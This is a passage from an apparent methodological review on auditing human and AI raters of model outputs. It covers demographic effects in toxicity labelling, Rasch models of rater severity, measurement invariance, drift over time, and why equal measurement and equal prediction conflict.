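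The figures also depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot. Participants who saw an AI's answer without sources or an explanation were right 67.2% of the time when the AI was right and 21.8% when it was wrong. They agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, but the researchers warn that this probably reflects their choice of questions. An auditor who tests raters only on questions known to mislead people will similarly underestimate how well they do on ordinary work.

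Experts also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects results from several medical studies. In one, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in a text. In another, clinicians with the source document beside them caught 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words caught 61.8% on average, but individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%. An auditor modeling these scores would need a content term because the task was hard for the group, and a rater term because some radiologists were far better at it than others.

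### Does a rater's identity matter?

Auditors often have too few checked labels to judge each rater on each kind of content. They could instead pool raters by age, sex or race. The best evidence on whether this works comes from studies of toxic and offensive language, but most of these measure how groups' ratings differ rather than which group is more accurate.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of American raters: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments. Overall differences were small. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, so if LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, the control group would call about 19.3% toxic. The difference between the control group and the African American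 group was not statistically significant.

The differences were larger on comments about identity. On about 12% of comments, a specialised group's average differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities in the study, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal. Neither side was consistently stricter, so many of the differences cancelled out in the totals. With only five raters in each group, some one-point gaps must be due to chance, but chance would not obviously explain why they were concentrated on comments about identity.

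Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, found clearer differences between groups. They asked 262 people, chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race, to rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were on a five-point scale. After adjusting for the comment, they found that Black raters gave scores about 0.29 points higher than white raters did, and that people in their early sixties gave higher scores than people under 25. Men and women did not differ significantly.

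*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the same ratings along with three other datasets. Its model included a term for each rater, which Pei and Jurgens's did not. Without that term, 50 ratings from one unusually strict person count as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group. The new analysis found that no demographic characteristic had a clear effect of its own on the offensiveness ratings. The same was true of a hate speech dataset that also recorded raters' attitudes.

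Most of the effects that remained in the offensiveness data came from features of the text, such as the number of hateful words. Two were interactions between rater traits and the text. Hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people. Maurer and colleagues' method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some real differences between groups. The patterns also varied a lot between datasets, so a difference found in one project may not appear in the next.

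### From groups to individuals

A real difference between groups may still be a poor guide to any one member. Assuming that an individual's traits match the group average is called the *ecological fallacy*. Pei and Jurgens found that Black and white raters' averages differ by 0.29 points. Suppose that within each group, individuals' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. A randomly chosen Black rater would then be stricter than a randomly chosen white rater about 61% of the time, so guessing which of the two was stricter from race alone would be wrong about 39% of the time.

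Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership adds to predicting individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people to train a model with a separate component for each rater. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

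The real demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions, and random groups did just as well. For women, the score out of 100 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. The model had already learned from each person's own labels, which may have contained whatever the demographic information could add, so the experiment doesn't show whether demographics would help predict a new rater's labels. But for an auditor who already has a rater's labels, those labels are a better guide than the rater's age or gender.

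### When groups disagree about the criterion

Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' average scores with the offensiveness scores that an earlier project had given the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for white raters but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. If an auditor treated the older scores as the truth, white raters would appear to be much better at recognising offensive comments. Pei and Jurgens instead suggest that the people who gave the older scores were probably mostly white.

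The size of the groups offers another explanation. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a sample that matches the US population, perhaps six would come from white raters and one from a Black rater. An average of six ratings contains less random error than a single rating. If one person's ratings correlate with the reference at $r$, and any two people's ratings correlate at $\rho$, the average of $K$ people correlates with the reference at

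$$r_K = r\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

Agreement among Pei and Jurgens's raters was 0.29. If we use that for $\rho$, a correlation of 0.42 for one person rises to 0.66 for an average of six. The whole gap could therefore appear even if individual Black and white raters matched the older scores equally well. An auditor can avoid this by comparing individuals, or by averaging the same number of people from each group.

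Even if a gap remained after this correction, it would not show that either group was less accurate. The groups might disagree about what counts as offensive, and the older scores cannot be used to settle that disagreement because they are opinions too. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which amateurs labelled more posts as racist or sexist than feminist and antiracist activists did. Whether the amateurs made more mistakes depends on whether the activists' labels are the right standard.

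Group differences are easier to interpret when a question has a definite answer, but their cause can't be inferred from the differences alone. In another of Pei and Jurgens's tasks, 459 people answered questions about short passages by highlighting the relevant words. After adjusting for the question, scores differed by race, age and education. The researchers note that the differences resemble existing inequalities in American education, but their survey could not test the cause. They also hand-checked 50 responses that had been marked imperfect, and in 8 of them the participant was right and the official answer was wrong.

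### Experience and working conditions

Grouping raters by experience is more promising, because practice can change skill directly. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) reports that non-experts often agree with experts about whether statements are true, and that the quality of their judgements improves as they gain experience. Jain and colleagues also found that their raters improved with practice. An auditor who compares this month's recruits with last year's may therefore be measuring the effect of practice, and should compare people at the same stage or add time on the job to the model.

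Working conditions might also change how the same person judges from one week to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculated how a stress effect would reach a reward model, and they suggest that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. The strain could come from other work, such as labeling violent material, or from preference work itself when prompts describe abuse or self-harm. If it comes from the preference work, a rater's choices should drift during a session as distressing prompts become more frequent.

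They make five predictions. The preference for validation should grow as a rater sees more distressing content. Models trained on the labels should show this style most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions. Models trained with raters who worked under different conditions should differ most on the same emotional topics. On distressing prompts, affected models should offer more validation relative to practical redirection. On borderline prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, they should respond supportively instead of giving a standard refusal.

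This hypothesis is untested. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with little direct evidence about people who compare model answers. Of the five predictions, only the one about growing exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern the models, and a company might have made its model warm and supportive on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their case would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions.

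A developer could test whether distressing material changes raters' preferences by randomly assigning raters to distressing or neutral material and then giving everyone the same comparisons. A difference between the groups would show that it does, but not which group's labels are more valid. If the goal is to help distressed users, the developer would also need to find out which of the preferred answers helped them.

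## Measurement invariance: whether raters use a scale in the same way

A rested rater and a stressed one may both give an answer 5 out of 7 for helpfulness and mean different things by it. If raters use a scale differently, a developer who compares two models can mistake a strict rater for a bad model. Psychometricians check for this with tests of *measurement invariance*. A scale is invariant if items with the same true level of a property get the same distribution of ratings, whichever group of raters scores them:

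$$P(X = x \mid \theta, G = g) = P(X = x \mid \theta)$$

Here $X$ is the rating, $\theta$ is the item's true level and $G$ is the rater's group. The equation must hold for every rating, level and group. For example, if 30% of the raters at one vendor would give a 7 to an answer at a given level of helpfulness, then 30% of the raters at another vendor must too, and the same goes for every other rating.

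The definition of measurement invariance compares only ratings of items at the same true level. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that two groups' average ratings can differ even when the scale is invariant. For example, a vendor that receives better answers will report higher scores. Equal averages don't prove invariance either, because a strict vendor rating good answers can report the same average as a lenient vendor rating worse ones.

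Unlike Cleary's method, tests of invariance need only the ratings, not a criterion. They therefore have to estimate the true level from those same ratings, which causes most of their weaknesses. The next section explains why labels can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### Four tests of a helpfulness scale

Suppose raters at two vendors score the same answers from 1 to 7 on four questions: how correct, complete, clear and friendly is the answer? The usual model writes the score on question $q$ from group $g$ as

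$$X_q = \nu_{qg} + \lambda_{qg}\theta + e_{qg}$$

The *intercept* $\nu$ is the average score for an answer of average helpfulness ($\theta = 0$). The *loading* $\lambda$ is how much the score rises with each unit of helpfulness, and $e$ is error. *Comparing RMSEA-Based Indices for Assessing Measurement Invariance in Confirmatory Factor Models* describes how researchers test invariance in steps, each requiring one more part of the model to be equal across groups.

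| Step | What must match | What a failure could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the property | One vendor's raters treat friendliness as part of helpfulness, and the other's treat it as a separate matter |
| Metric | Loadings | An extra unit of helpfulness raises the completeness score by one point at one vendor and by half a point at the other |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Equally helpful answers score a point lower for clarity at one vendor, at every level of helpfulness |
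| Strict | Error variances | Equally helpful answers get the same average scores, but one vendor's scores are more scattered |

The level of invariance a scale reaches determines what a developer can compare. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports*, a psychological study that uses the same steps, explains that metric invariance is enough to compare correlations between groups. Comparing averages also requires scalar invariance. If a developer sends one model's answers to the first vendor and another model's to the second without checking the intercepts, they may choose the worse model.

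According to *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, most studies skip the last step, the test for equal error, because unequal error does not bias a comparison of averages. An auditor of raters should still run it, because measurement invariance requires the whole distribution of ratings to match. The test also shows which scores are more scattered and therefore less reliable, which is part of what the auditor wants to know.

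### The many-facet Rasch model

To compare individual raters, psychometricians often use the *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre published in 1989. It gives the log odds that a rater chooses mark $k$ over the mark just below it:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

- $\theta_n$ is the true level of answer $n$.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. If few answers score well for completeness, that question has a high difficulty.
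- $\alpha_j$ is the *severity* of rater $j$, a close relative of the threshold in signal detection theory.
- $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of the step up to mark $k$.

The unit is the *logit*, and one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose raters can call an answer unhelpful, fairly helpful or very helpful. The answer's level is 1, the question's difficulty is 0, and the two steps have difficulties of −1 and 1. A lenient rater has a severity of −1. For this rater, the log odds are $1 - 0 + 1 + 1 = 3$ for the step up to "fairly helpful" and $1 - 0 + 1 - 1 = 1$ for the step up to "very helpful". To turn these into probabilities, give the lowest mark a weight of 1, the middle mark $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and the top mark $e^{3+1} \approx 54.6$, and divide each weight by their sum:

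$$P(\text{very helpful}) = \frac{54.6}{1 + 20.1 + 54.6} \approx 72\%$$

A severe rater with a severity of 1 has log odds of 1 and −1, so the weights are 1, 2.7 and 1.

| | Unhelpful | Fairly helpful | Very helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Severe rater | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Real raters can differ by more than these two logits. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model*, a study of a survey for choosing chief residents at a hospital, the severities of 55 raters ranged from −2.17 to 2.26. Five raters gave all six candidates the top mark on every question they answered. Correcting for severity cannot help with such ratings, because they contain no information about which candidates were better.

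The model can distinguish a strict rater from a bad batch of answers only if raters score some of the same answers. This overlap can be indirect. If rater 1 shares some answers with rater 2, and rater 2 shares others with rater 3, the model can compare raters 1 and 3. But if one team's raters never score anything that another team scores, the ratings can't show whether that team is stricter or was given worse answers.

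The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally good at telling answers apart. A rater who clicks at random may get an ordinary severity estimate, and would then show up only in the *residuals*, the gaps between the marks the rater gave and the marks the model predicted.

Residuals can also reveal differences that remain after correcting for severity. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries, and separately to ratings by 17 small language models. The two estimates of a summary's quality correlated at 0.37, but the average sizes of the residuals for each summary on each question correlated at only 0.15. People and models therefore tended to give unexpected ratings in different places, with the models most erratic on factual consistency and the people on coherence. Noise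 probably lowered the second correlation somewhat, since an average of eight residuals is imprecise.

### Severity that depends on the content

A rater may be stricter about some content than about the rest. *Differential rater functioning* occurs when severity shifts with a feature of the item that should not matter, such as the group it mentions. Auditors detect it by adding an interaction term:

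$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \beta_{jm}$$

Here $\beta_{jm}$ is the extra severity of rater $j$ towards content of kind $m$. Suppose the lenient rater is one logit stricter about answers with spelling mistakes, although the instructions say to ignore spelling. The chance that this rater gives the example answer "very helpful" falls from 72% to 47% if it contains such mistakes. This rater is still more generous than the severe one, so comparing their overall severity would not reveal the problem.

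Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for such shifts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Its raters answered ten questions about each social media comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Higher marks mean a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

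The researchers estimated two severities for each of 4,276 raters, one from comments about Black people and one from comments about white people. They then compared how readily a rater would give the higher of two neighbouring marks to equally hateful comments about each group. The odds of giving the higher mark when the comment was about Black people, rather than white people, were typically 1.42 times as high for Black raters and 0.97 times as high for white raters. If a comment about white people had a 50% chance of getting the higher mark, an equally hateful comment about Black people would have a 59% chance with a Black rater and a 49% chance with a white rater.

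The estimates for individuals are much weaker. The data contained 7,333 ratings of comments about white people, or fewer than two for each of these raters, and most individual interaction terms were not significant. The researchers therefore also fitted a single term for each pairing of a rater's race and a target's race. In most racial groups, raters gave higher marks to comments about their own group, and the difference was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that raters' identities matter most for comments about identity.

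Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because there is no agreed truth about how hateful a comment is. They still recommend interventions to help majority-group raters notice what members of targeted groups notice. That may be a good policy, but the model can't justify it. Because the model estimates each comment's hatefulness from the same raters' marks, it can show that the groups differ but not which group is right.

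### Questions that work differently, and anchors

A question on the rating form can also be at fault. A question, or item, shows *differential item functioning* when it gets different answers for two groups at the same true level. The difference is *uniform* if the gap in log odds between the groups is the same at every level, and *non-uniform* otherwise. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* notes that a failure at the scalar step is a sign of differential item functioning.

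To find such questions, an auditor has to know which others work properly. Wallin and Huang show why with an example, adapted here to labels. Suppose raters answer five yes-or-no questions about the harm in English and Spanish posts, which are equally harmful on average. The first three questions work the same way in both languages, but when the post is in Spanish, raters say yes more readily to the fourth, by 0.6 logits, and to the fifth, by 0.8 logits.

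The auditor doesn't know this and has to choose an *anchor*, a question the analysis assumes is the same for both groups. The table shows what happens if the auditor picks question 5.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Average harm of Spanish posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Same as English |
| Estimate with Q5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 higher |

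The three sound questions now look faulty, the worst question looks perfect, and Spanish posts appear more harmful than English ones. Both rows predict exactly the same ratings, so the auditor cannot tell which is correct, no matter how much data they collect.

When researchers don't know which questions are sound, one of many ways to choose anchors is to pick the solution that minimizes the sum of the shifts' absolute values. In this simple model, that sets the median shift to zero, which gives the right answer here because three of the five questions are sound. But if the true shifts were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, the method would treat the two questions with a shift of 0.6 as sound and flag the two sound questions as faulty. The method assumes that faults are uncommon, and Wallin and Huang point out that the responses alone can't justify this assumption.

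In a rater audit, unlike in most school testing, a team can randomly assign posts to two groups of raters, so any overall gap beyond chance between the groups' ratings must come from the raters. Random assignment can't help with a comparison between English and Spanish posts, because nobody can randomly assign a post's language. For that comparison, the auditor needs anchors, and the best ones are posts whose harm someone has established independently.

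### Correcting a ranking for severity

A developer who knows the raters' severities can use the estimates of $\theta$ instead of the raw scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) tried this in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, using ratings from OpenAI's early research on training models to summarise. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models and human writers.

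Their version of the model gives each rater separate step difficulties, so it can detect *centrality*, a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. If the severe rater in the earlier example had steps of −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1, the chance of that rater giving the middle mark would rise from 58% to 79%. Three of the fifteen raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also stayed near the middle of the scale.

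T5 had the highest raw average score of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, including rater 10, had scored one of these two models.

Some of the change in ranking may come from differences between the scales' zero points. The paper fits a separate model for each of the 19 sources, because a single model covering all of them could not be estimated. Each model sets its own zero point, and the paper describes no anchors that connect the 19 scales. It also has no criterion for testing whether the new order is closer to the truth than the old one, and it calls the results a proof of concept.

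They also suggest flagging raters whose severity or centrality is in the most extreme 5%. This is a sensible way to decide whom to review first, but it will flag about the same number of raters whether the team is good or bad.

### Nine language models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the hate speech corpus to compare AI raters with human ones. The full corpus has 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters. They first calibrated the scale with the human ratings alone, which gave each comment a score and each question a difficulty. They then held those values fixed and estimated the severity of nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

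All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18, and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had a severity of −0.76. This means that, for the same comment and question, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the more hateful of two adjacent ratings were about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to rate comments as hateful less readily, with a correlation of 0.52.

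The severity of these models varies by question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each model on each question, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant. Every model was more likely to say yes to the general question about hate speech than its overall severity predicted, and the models were mostly less likely to report dehumanisation, violence or genocide. For example, people and models agreed that one comment about disabled people was violent. But 75% of people also called it genocidal, while the models did so in only 11% of their answers. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the most serious questions more literally.

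Asking the questions in reverse order made most of the nine models less likely to give the more hateful rating. The change was significant for the four least capable models, and it cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the more hateful rating by almost half.

They also looked for differential rater functioning by the group that a comment targets, and 82 of 126 terms were significant. All nine models reacted more strongly to comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and most reacted less strongly to comments about gay people. These differences could come from the human raters, who supplied the scores behind the scale. If people underrate hatred of Muslims, a model that judged those comments correctly would also react more strongly than the scale predicted.

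The study's most useful warning for auditors concerns agreement. Each step up the scale should be harder than the last, so that "strongly agree" takes more hatred than "agree". When Sachdeva and Boudol calibrated a scale with the models' ratings alone, the steps for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. Yet the models agreed well with each other about violence, at 0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and about dehumanisation, at 0.723. (Agreement about genocide was lower, at 0.547.)

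High agreement and disordered steps can easily occur together. Suppose a three-mark scale has steps of 1 and then −1, so the second step is easier than the first. A rater who is equally drawn to both ends will choose each end 42% of the time and the middle mark 16%. If all raters jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at about the same point, they will agree closely, but the marks in between will mean very little. A developer who treated those marks as equal steps in harm would infer distinctions that the ratings don't support.

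Human raters had not used the full range of answers properly either, so the scale that Sachdeva and Boudol calibrated on human ratings reduces all three questions to two possible answers, such as whether or not a comment calls for genocide. When Sachdeva and Boudol merged the models' answers in the same way, the models' scale put 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.92. We can't tell from that correlation how much the disordered steps would harm a ranking, because merging the answers had removed them. The agreement figures come from a smaller set of 70 comments, so they are not based on exactly the same ratings as the disordered steps.

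### Drift in raters' standards

Severity can also change over time, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) advises testing programmes to monitor it. If a model's average helpfulness score falls between March and June, its answers may have become worse, the raters may have become stricter, or the team may have hired stricter raters. Researchers can track changes within a rater by estimating that rater's severity separately for each period. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* proposes linking each period's severity to the one before, which stabilises the estimates when a rater has few ratings in a period.

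Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show how a change of staff can hide an improvement. They studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Reviewer A worked on every batch, and reviewer B joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. The average score in batch $t$ is roughly

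$$\bar{y}_t = \theta_t + \sum_r s_{rt}\gamma_r$$

where $\theta_t$ is the agent's true quality, $s_{rt}$ is the share of the batch that reviewer $r$ scored, and $\gamma_r$ is how far above or below the reference that reviewer scores. Within the same batches, B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. From early May to early August, the agent improved by an estimated 0.48 standard deviations, but B's arrival lowered the average by 0.34. The raw average rose by only 0.13, and over the whole period its trend was almost flat.

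Zhang and Esposito could separate the two effects only because the reviewers' work overlapped. If B had replaced A in May, they could not have told whether the agent had declined or the new reviewer was stricter. The reviewers shared batches but not individual recordings, so the comparison assumes that neither got the harder half. A's own scores also rose, by 0.12 standard deviations a month, which supports the conclusion without any correction for B.

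Subtracting one number from B's scores would have been a poor fix. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A about delays in the conversation but only 0.13 stricter about its structure, and B reported fewer critical failures than A. The overall gap also varied more between batches than chance would explain, from 0.53 to 0.90. At least one reviewer's standards may have changed, or some batches may have been split unevenly.

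Overlap can't reveal drift that the reviewers share. If A and B both became more lenient at the same rate, the gap between them would stay the same and the agent would appear to improve. Zhang and Esposito therefore looked for evidence outside the ratings. Support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month compared with requests about technical issues, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. A team can also mix old items into new batches. An old recording hasn't changed, so if its scores rise, the reviewers have become more lenient. This works best once the reviewers have forgotten their earlier scores.

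### Biases that all raters share

Shared drift is one case of a general limit. The Rasch model uses only the difference between an item's level and a rater's severity. If we add the same number $c$ to both, nothing changes:

$$(\theta_n + c) - (\alpha_j + c) = \theta_n - \alpha_j$$

Researchers therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the raters as a whole are too strict. They usually set the average severity to zero by convention.

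A shared bias towards one kind of content is just as invisible. Suppose every rater overrates confident answers by one logit. The model will then overestimate $\theta$ for those answers by one logit. No rater will look severe or lenient, the interaction terms will be zero, and the residuals will be no larger than usual. Every group of raters will pass all four tests of invariance because they all make the same mistake.

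An auditor can expose this bias by using items with known levels as anchors. If specialists have established how good 50 confident and 50 hesitant answers are, the auditor can fix $\theta$ for those 100 answers instead of estimating it from the ratings. All the raters will then appear about one logit more lenient towards the confident answers than towards the hesitant ones.

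## Why equal measurement and equal prediction conflict

When a rater scores two kinds of content in exactly the same way, the scores usually won't predict the truth equally well for both. In papers published between 1995 and 2007, the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed that if two groups differ in their average true level, a measure that works the same way in both will generally predict the criterion differently for each. If the predictions for such groups are identical, the measure probably works differently in each group.

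*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) suggests that many psychologists missed this conflict because they confused the criterion with the property the test measures. They may also have assumed that if two groups share a line for predicting the criterion from the score, they must also share one for predicting the score from the criterion.

### A fair rater with two prediction lines

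Suppose a rater scores the harm in medical advice and in recipes. Each score is the true level of harm plus random error, $X = \theta + e$, and the error is equally large for both kinds of content. The criterion is $Y = \beta\theta + u$, where $\beta$ is the effect of the true level and $u$ is everything else that affects the criterion. The true levels have the same variance within each kind of content $g$, but their averages $\mu_g$ differ.

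The scores have reliability $\rho$, so the best estimate of an item's true level is a compromise between its score and the average for its kind:

$$E(\theta \mid X, g) = \rho X + (1-\rho)\mu_g$$

The statistician Truman Kelley published this formula in 1927. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the line for predicting the criterion:

$$E(Y \mid X, g) = \beta\rho X + \beta(1-\rho)\mu_g$$

The slope is the same for both kinds of content, but the intercepts differ by

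$$\beta(1-\rho)(\mu_{\text{medical}} - \mu_{\text{recipes}})$$

With an effect of 1, a reliability of 0.8 and a gap of 1 between the averages, the difference in predicted harm is 0.2. If recipes average 0 and medical advice averages 1, a score of 2 predicts a harm of 1.6 for a recipe and 1.8 for medical advice. The rater has treated both alike, but error is more likely to have raised the recipe's score. The same formula explains the earlier example, in which a score of 50 predicted a harm of 52 for one kind of content and 48 for another.

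A rater could remove the difference by using Kelley's formula in their head. When unsure about a post, they would move its score towards the average for its kind. Each score would then predict the same harm for both kinds, and the rater's errors would be smaller on average. But medical advice would score 0.2 points higher than equally harmful recipes, so the scale would fail a test of measurement invariance.

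The conflict disappears if the two kinds of content have the same average and spread, or if the scores contain no random error. If the spreads differ, the slopes usually differ too. For example, if the error variance is 0.25, scores have a reliability of 0.8 where the true levels have a variance of 1, but only 0.5 where they have a variance of 0.25. With an effect of 1, these reliabilities are also the slopes. (Rater G's line stayed the same in a more uniform queue in an earlier example. This can happen if someone chose the posts by their scores, but not if the posts' true levels are simply more alike.)

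### How large is the difference?

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, works out the case in which the criterion is the true level itself. If the reliabilities are $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and the second group's average true level is higher by $\kappa$, then two items with the same score differ in expected true level by

$$\kappa(1-\rho_2) + (\rho_2-\rho_1)C$$

where $C$ is how far the score lies above the first group's average, in units of the true level. The first term is the difference derived above. The second grows towards the ends of the scale, so unequal reliability matters most for extreme scores.

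Sočan illustrates this with a ten-question survey of psychological resilience, scored from 0 to 40. People with more education averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher, but their scores were less reliable (0.79 versus 0.84). Below a score of 32.8, a more educated person was probably more resilient than a less educated person with the same score, and above it the reverse was true. Sočan tentatively treats differences smaller than 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, and the difference exceeded that only for scores of 12 or lower.

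By this standard, the problem is often minor for a good test. If both groups' scores are equally reliable, with a reliability of at least 0.7, and their averages differ by no more than half a standard deviation, the spurious difference is at most 0.15. Single labels can be much less reliable. Reliability was at most 0.3 for the psychiatrists who rated mental health replies, and at 0.3 a gap of half a standard deviation produces a spurious difference of 0.35. Averaging ten such raters would raise the reliability to 0.81 and reduce the difference to about 0.09, if their errors were independent.

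### Reversing the regression

An auditor who runs the regression in both directions can get contradictory verdicts on a fair rater. Suppose the criterion, perhaps a specialist's scores, also has a reliability of 0.8. When the rater gives a recipe and a piece of medical advice the same score, the specialist's score will be 0.2 higher on average for the medical advice, so the rater seems too harsh towards it. When the specialist gives the two the same score, the rater's score will be 0.2 higher on average for the medical advice, so the rater seems too lenient.

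Millsap turned this pattern into a test in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998). Olivera Aguilar explains the logic in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (2010), a thesis that Millsap supervised. If both the score and the criterion measure the groups identically, and the slopes are equal, the group with the higher average must have the higher intercept both when the score predicts the criterion and when the criterion predicts the score. In one of Millsap's datasets, with 68,766 people, one group had higher averages on both measures and the higher intercept in the first regression, but the lower intercept in the second. Random error alone could not explain that, so at least one of the measures probably measured the groups differently.

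Passing the test doesn't prove that the rater is fair, because a small bias can leave both intercepts in the expected order. Equal prediction doesn't prove fairness either. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) made this point in the title of a comment, *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*.

### Yes-or-no labels

Rater A correctly labels 90% of harmful items and 90% of harmless ones. Suppose this holds for both medical posts and recipes, but 20% of medical posts are harmful and only 2% of recipes are. As before, 69% of A's flags on medical posts are correct, but only about 16% of A's flags on recipes are. If A labelled 1,000 of each and an auditor fitted one line to all 2,000, every flag would appear 53% likely to be correct, which is too low for medical posts and far too high for recipes.

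For 69% of A's recipe flags to be correct, A would have to catch the same 18 harmful recipes but wrongly flag only 8 harmless ones instead of 98. A would then be about 12 times as likely to flag a harmless medical post as a harmless recipe. The two lines would still differ, because 2.7% of the medical posts that A passes are harmful. Matching that rate among passed recipes too would require more than 2% of all recipes to be harmful, but only 2% are, so A could not make the lines identical however it labelled the recipes.

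*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) reports that researchers rediscovered a version of this conflict in two 2017 papers on algorithmic fairness, apparently without knowing the earlier work. They showed that if two groups have different shares of positive cases, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity in both must have different predictive values.

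The odds ratio avoids this problem. A's flag multiplies the odds of harm by 81 for medical posts and for recipes, because the odds ratio depends only on sensitivity and specificity:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 81$$

But this works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same for both kinds of content, and a fair rater may not achieve that.

### When the odds ratio changes too

Harm often comes in degrees, and "harmful" then means above some cutoff. Raters make most of their mistakes on items near the cutoff, so a rater's sensitivity and specificity depend on how many borderline items there are. In the next example, which extends one by Borsboom and colleagues, a rater's chance of flagging an item depends only on the item's level of harm, not on whether it is a joke or a threat.

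| | Clearly harmless | Borderline harmless | Borderline harmful | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag | 2% | 16% | 84% | 98% |
| Jokes, per 1,000 | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| Threats, per 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 100 | 400 |

The rater treats equally harmful jokes and threats identically, yet every measure of accuracy differs.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Odds ratio |
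|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 86.8% | 95.2% | 82% | 97% | 130 |
| Threats | 95.2% | 91.0% | 91% | 95% | 201 |

Most harmful jokes are borderline, so the rater misses 13% of them, compared with 5% of harmful threats. Borsboom and colleagues describe this as a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes in the combined data. An auditor who saw only the second table might think the rater was worse at recognising harmful jokes.

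Borsboom and colleagues proved more generally that, when two groups have bell-shaped distributions with equal spreads, the group with the higher average has higher sensitivity and positive predictive value, while the other group has higher specificity and negative predictive value. They also simulated two groups of equal size whose averages were one standard deviation apart, and selected the top 5% or 25% overall. The groups' sensitivities differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, and with less reliable tests their positive predictive values differed by as much as 20 points.

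They suggest this mechanism may partly explain why admission tests tend to predict higher grades for minority students than they earn. The mechanism requires that the groups really differ in what the test measures, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

Part of their result for groups with unequal spreads was backwards, and Heesen and Romeijn corrected it. The result depends on how far each group's average lies above the cutoff $c$, measured in that group's own standard deviations:

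$$\frac{\mu_g - c}{\sigma_g}$$

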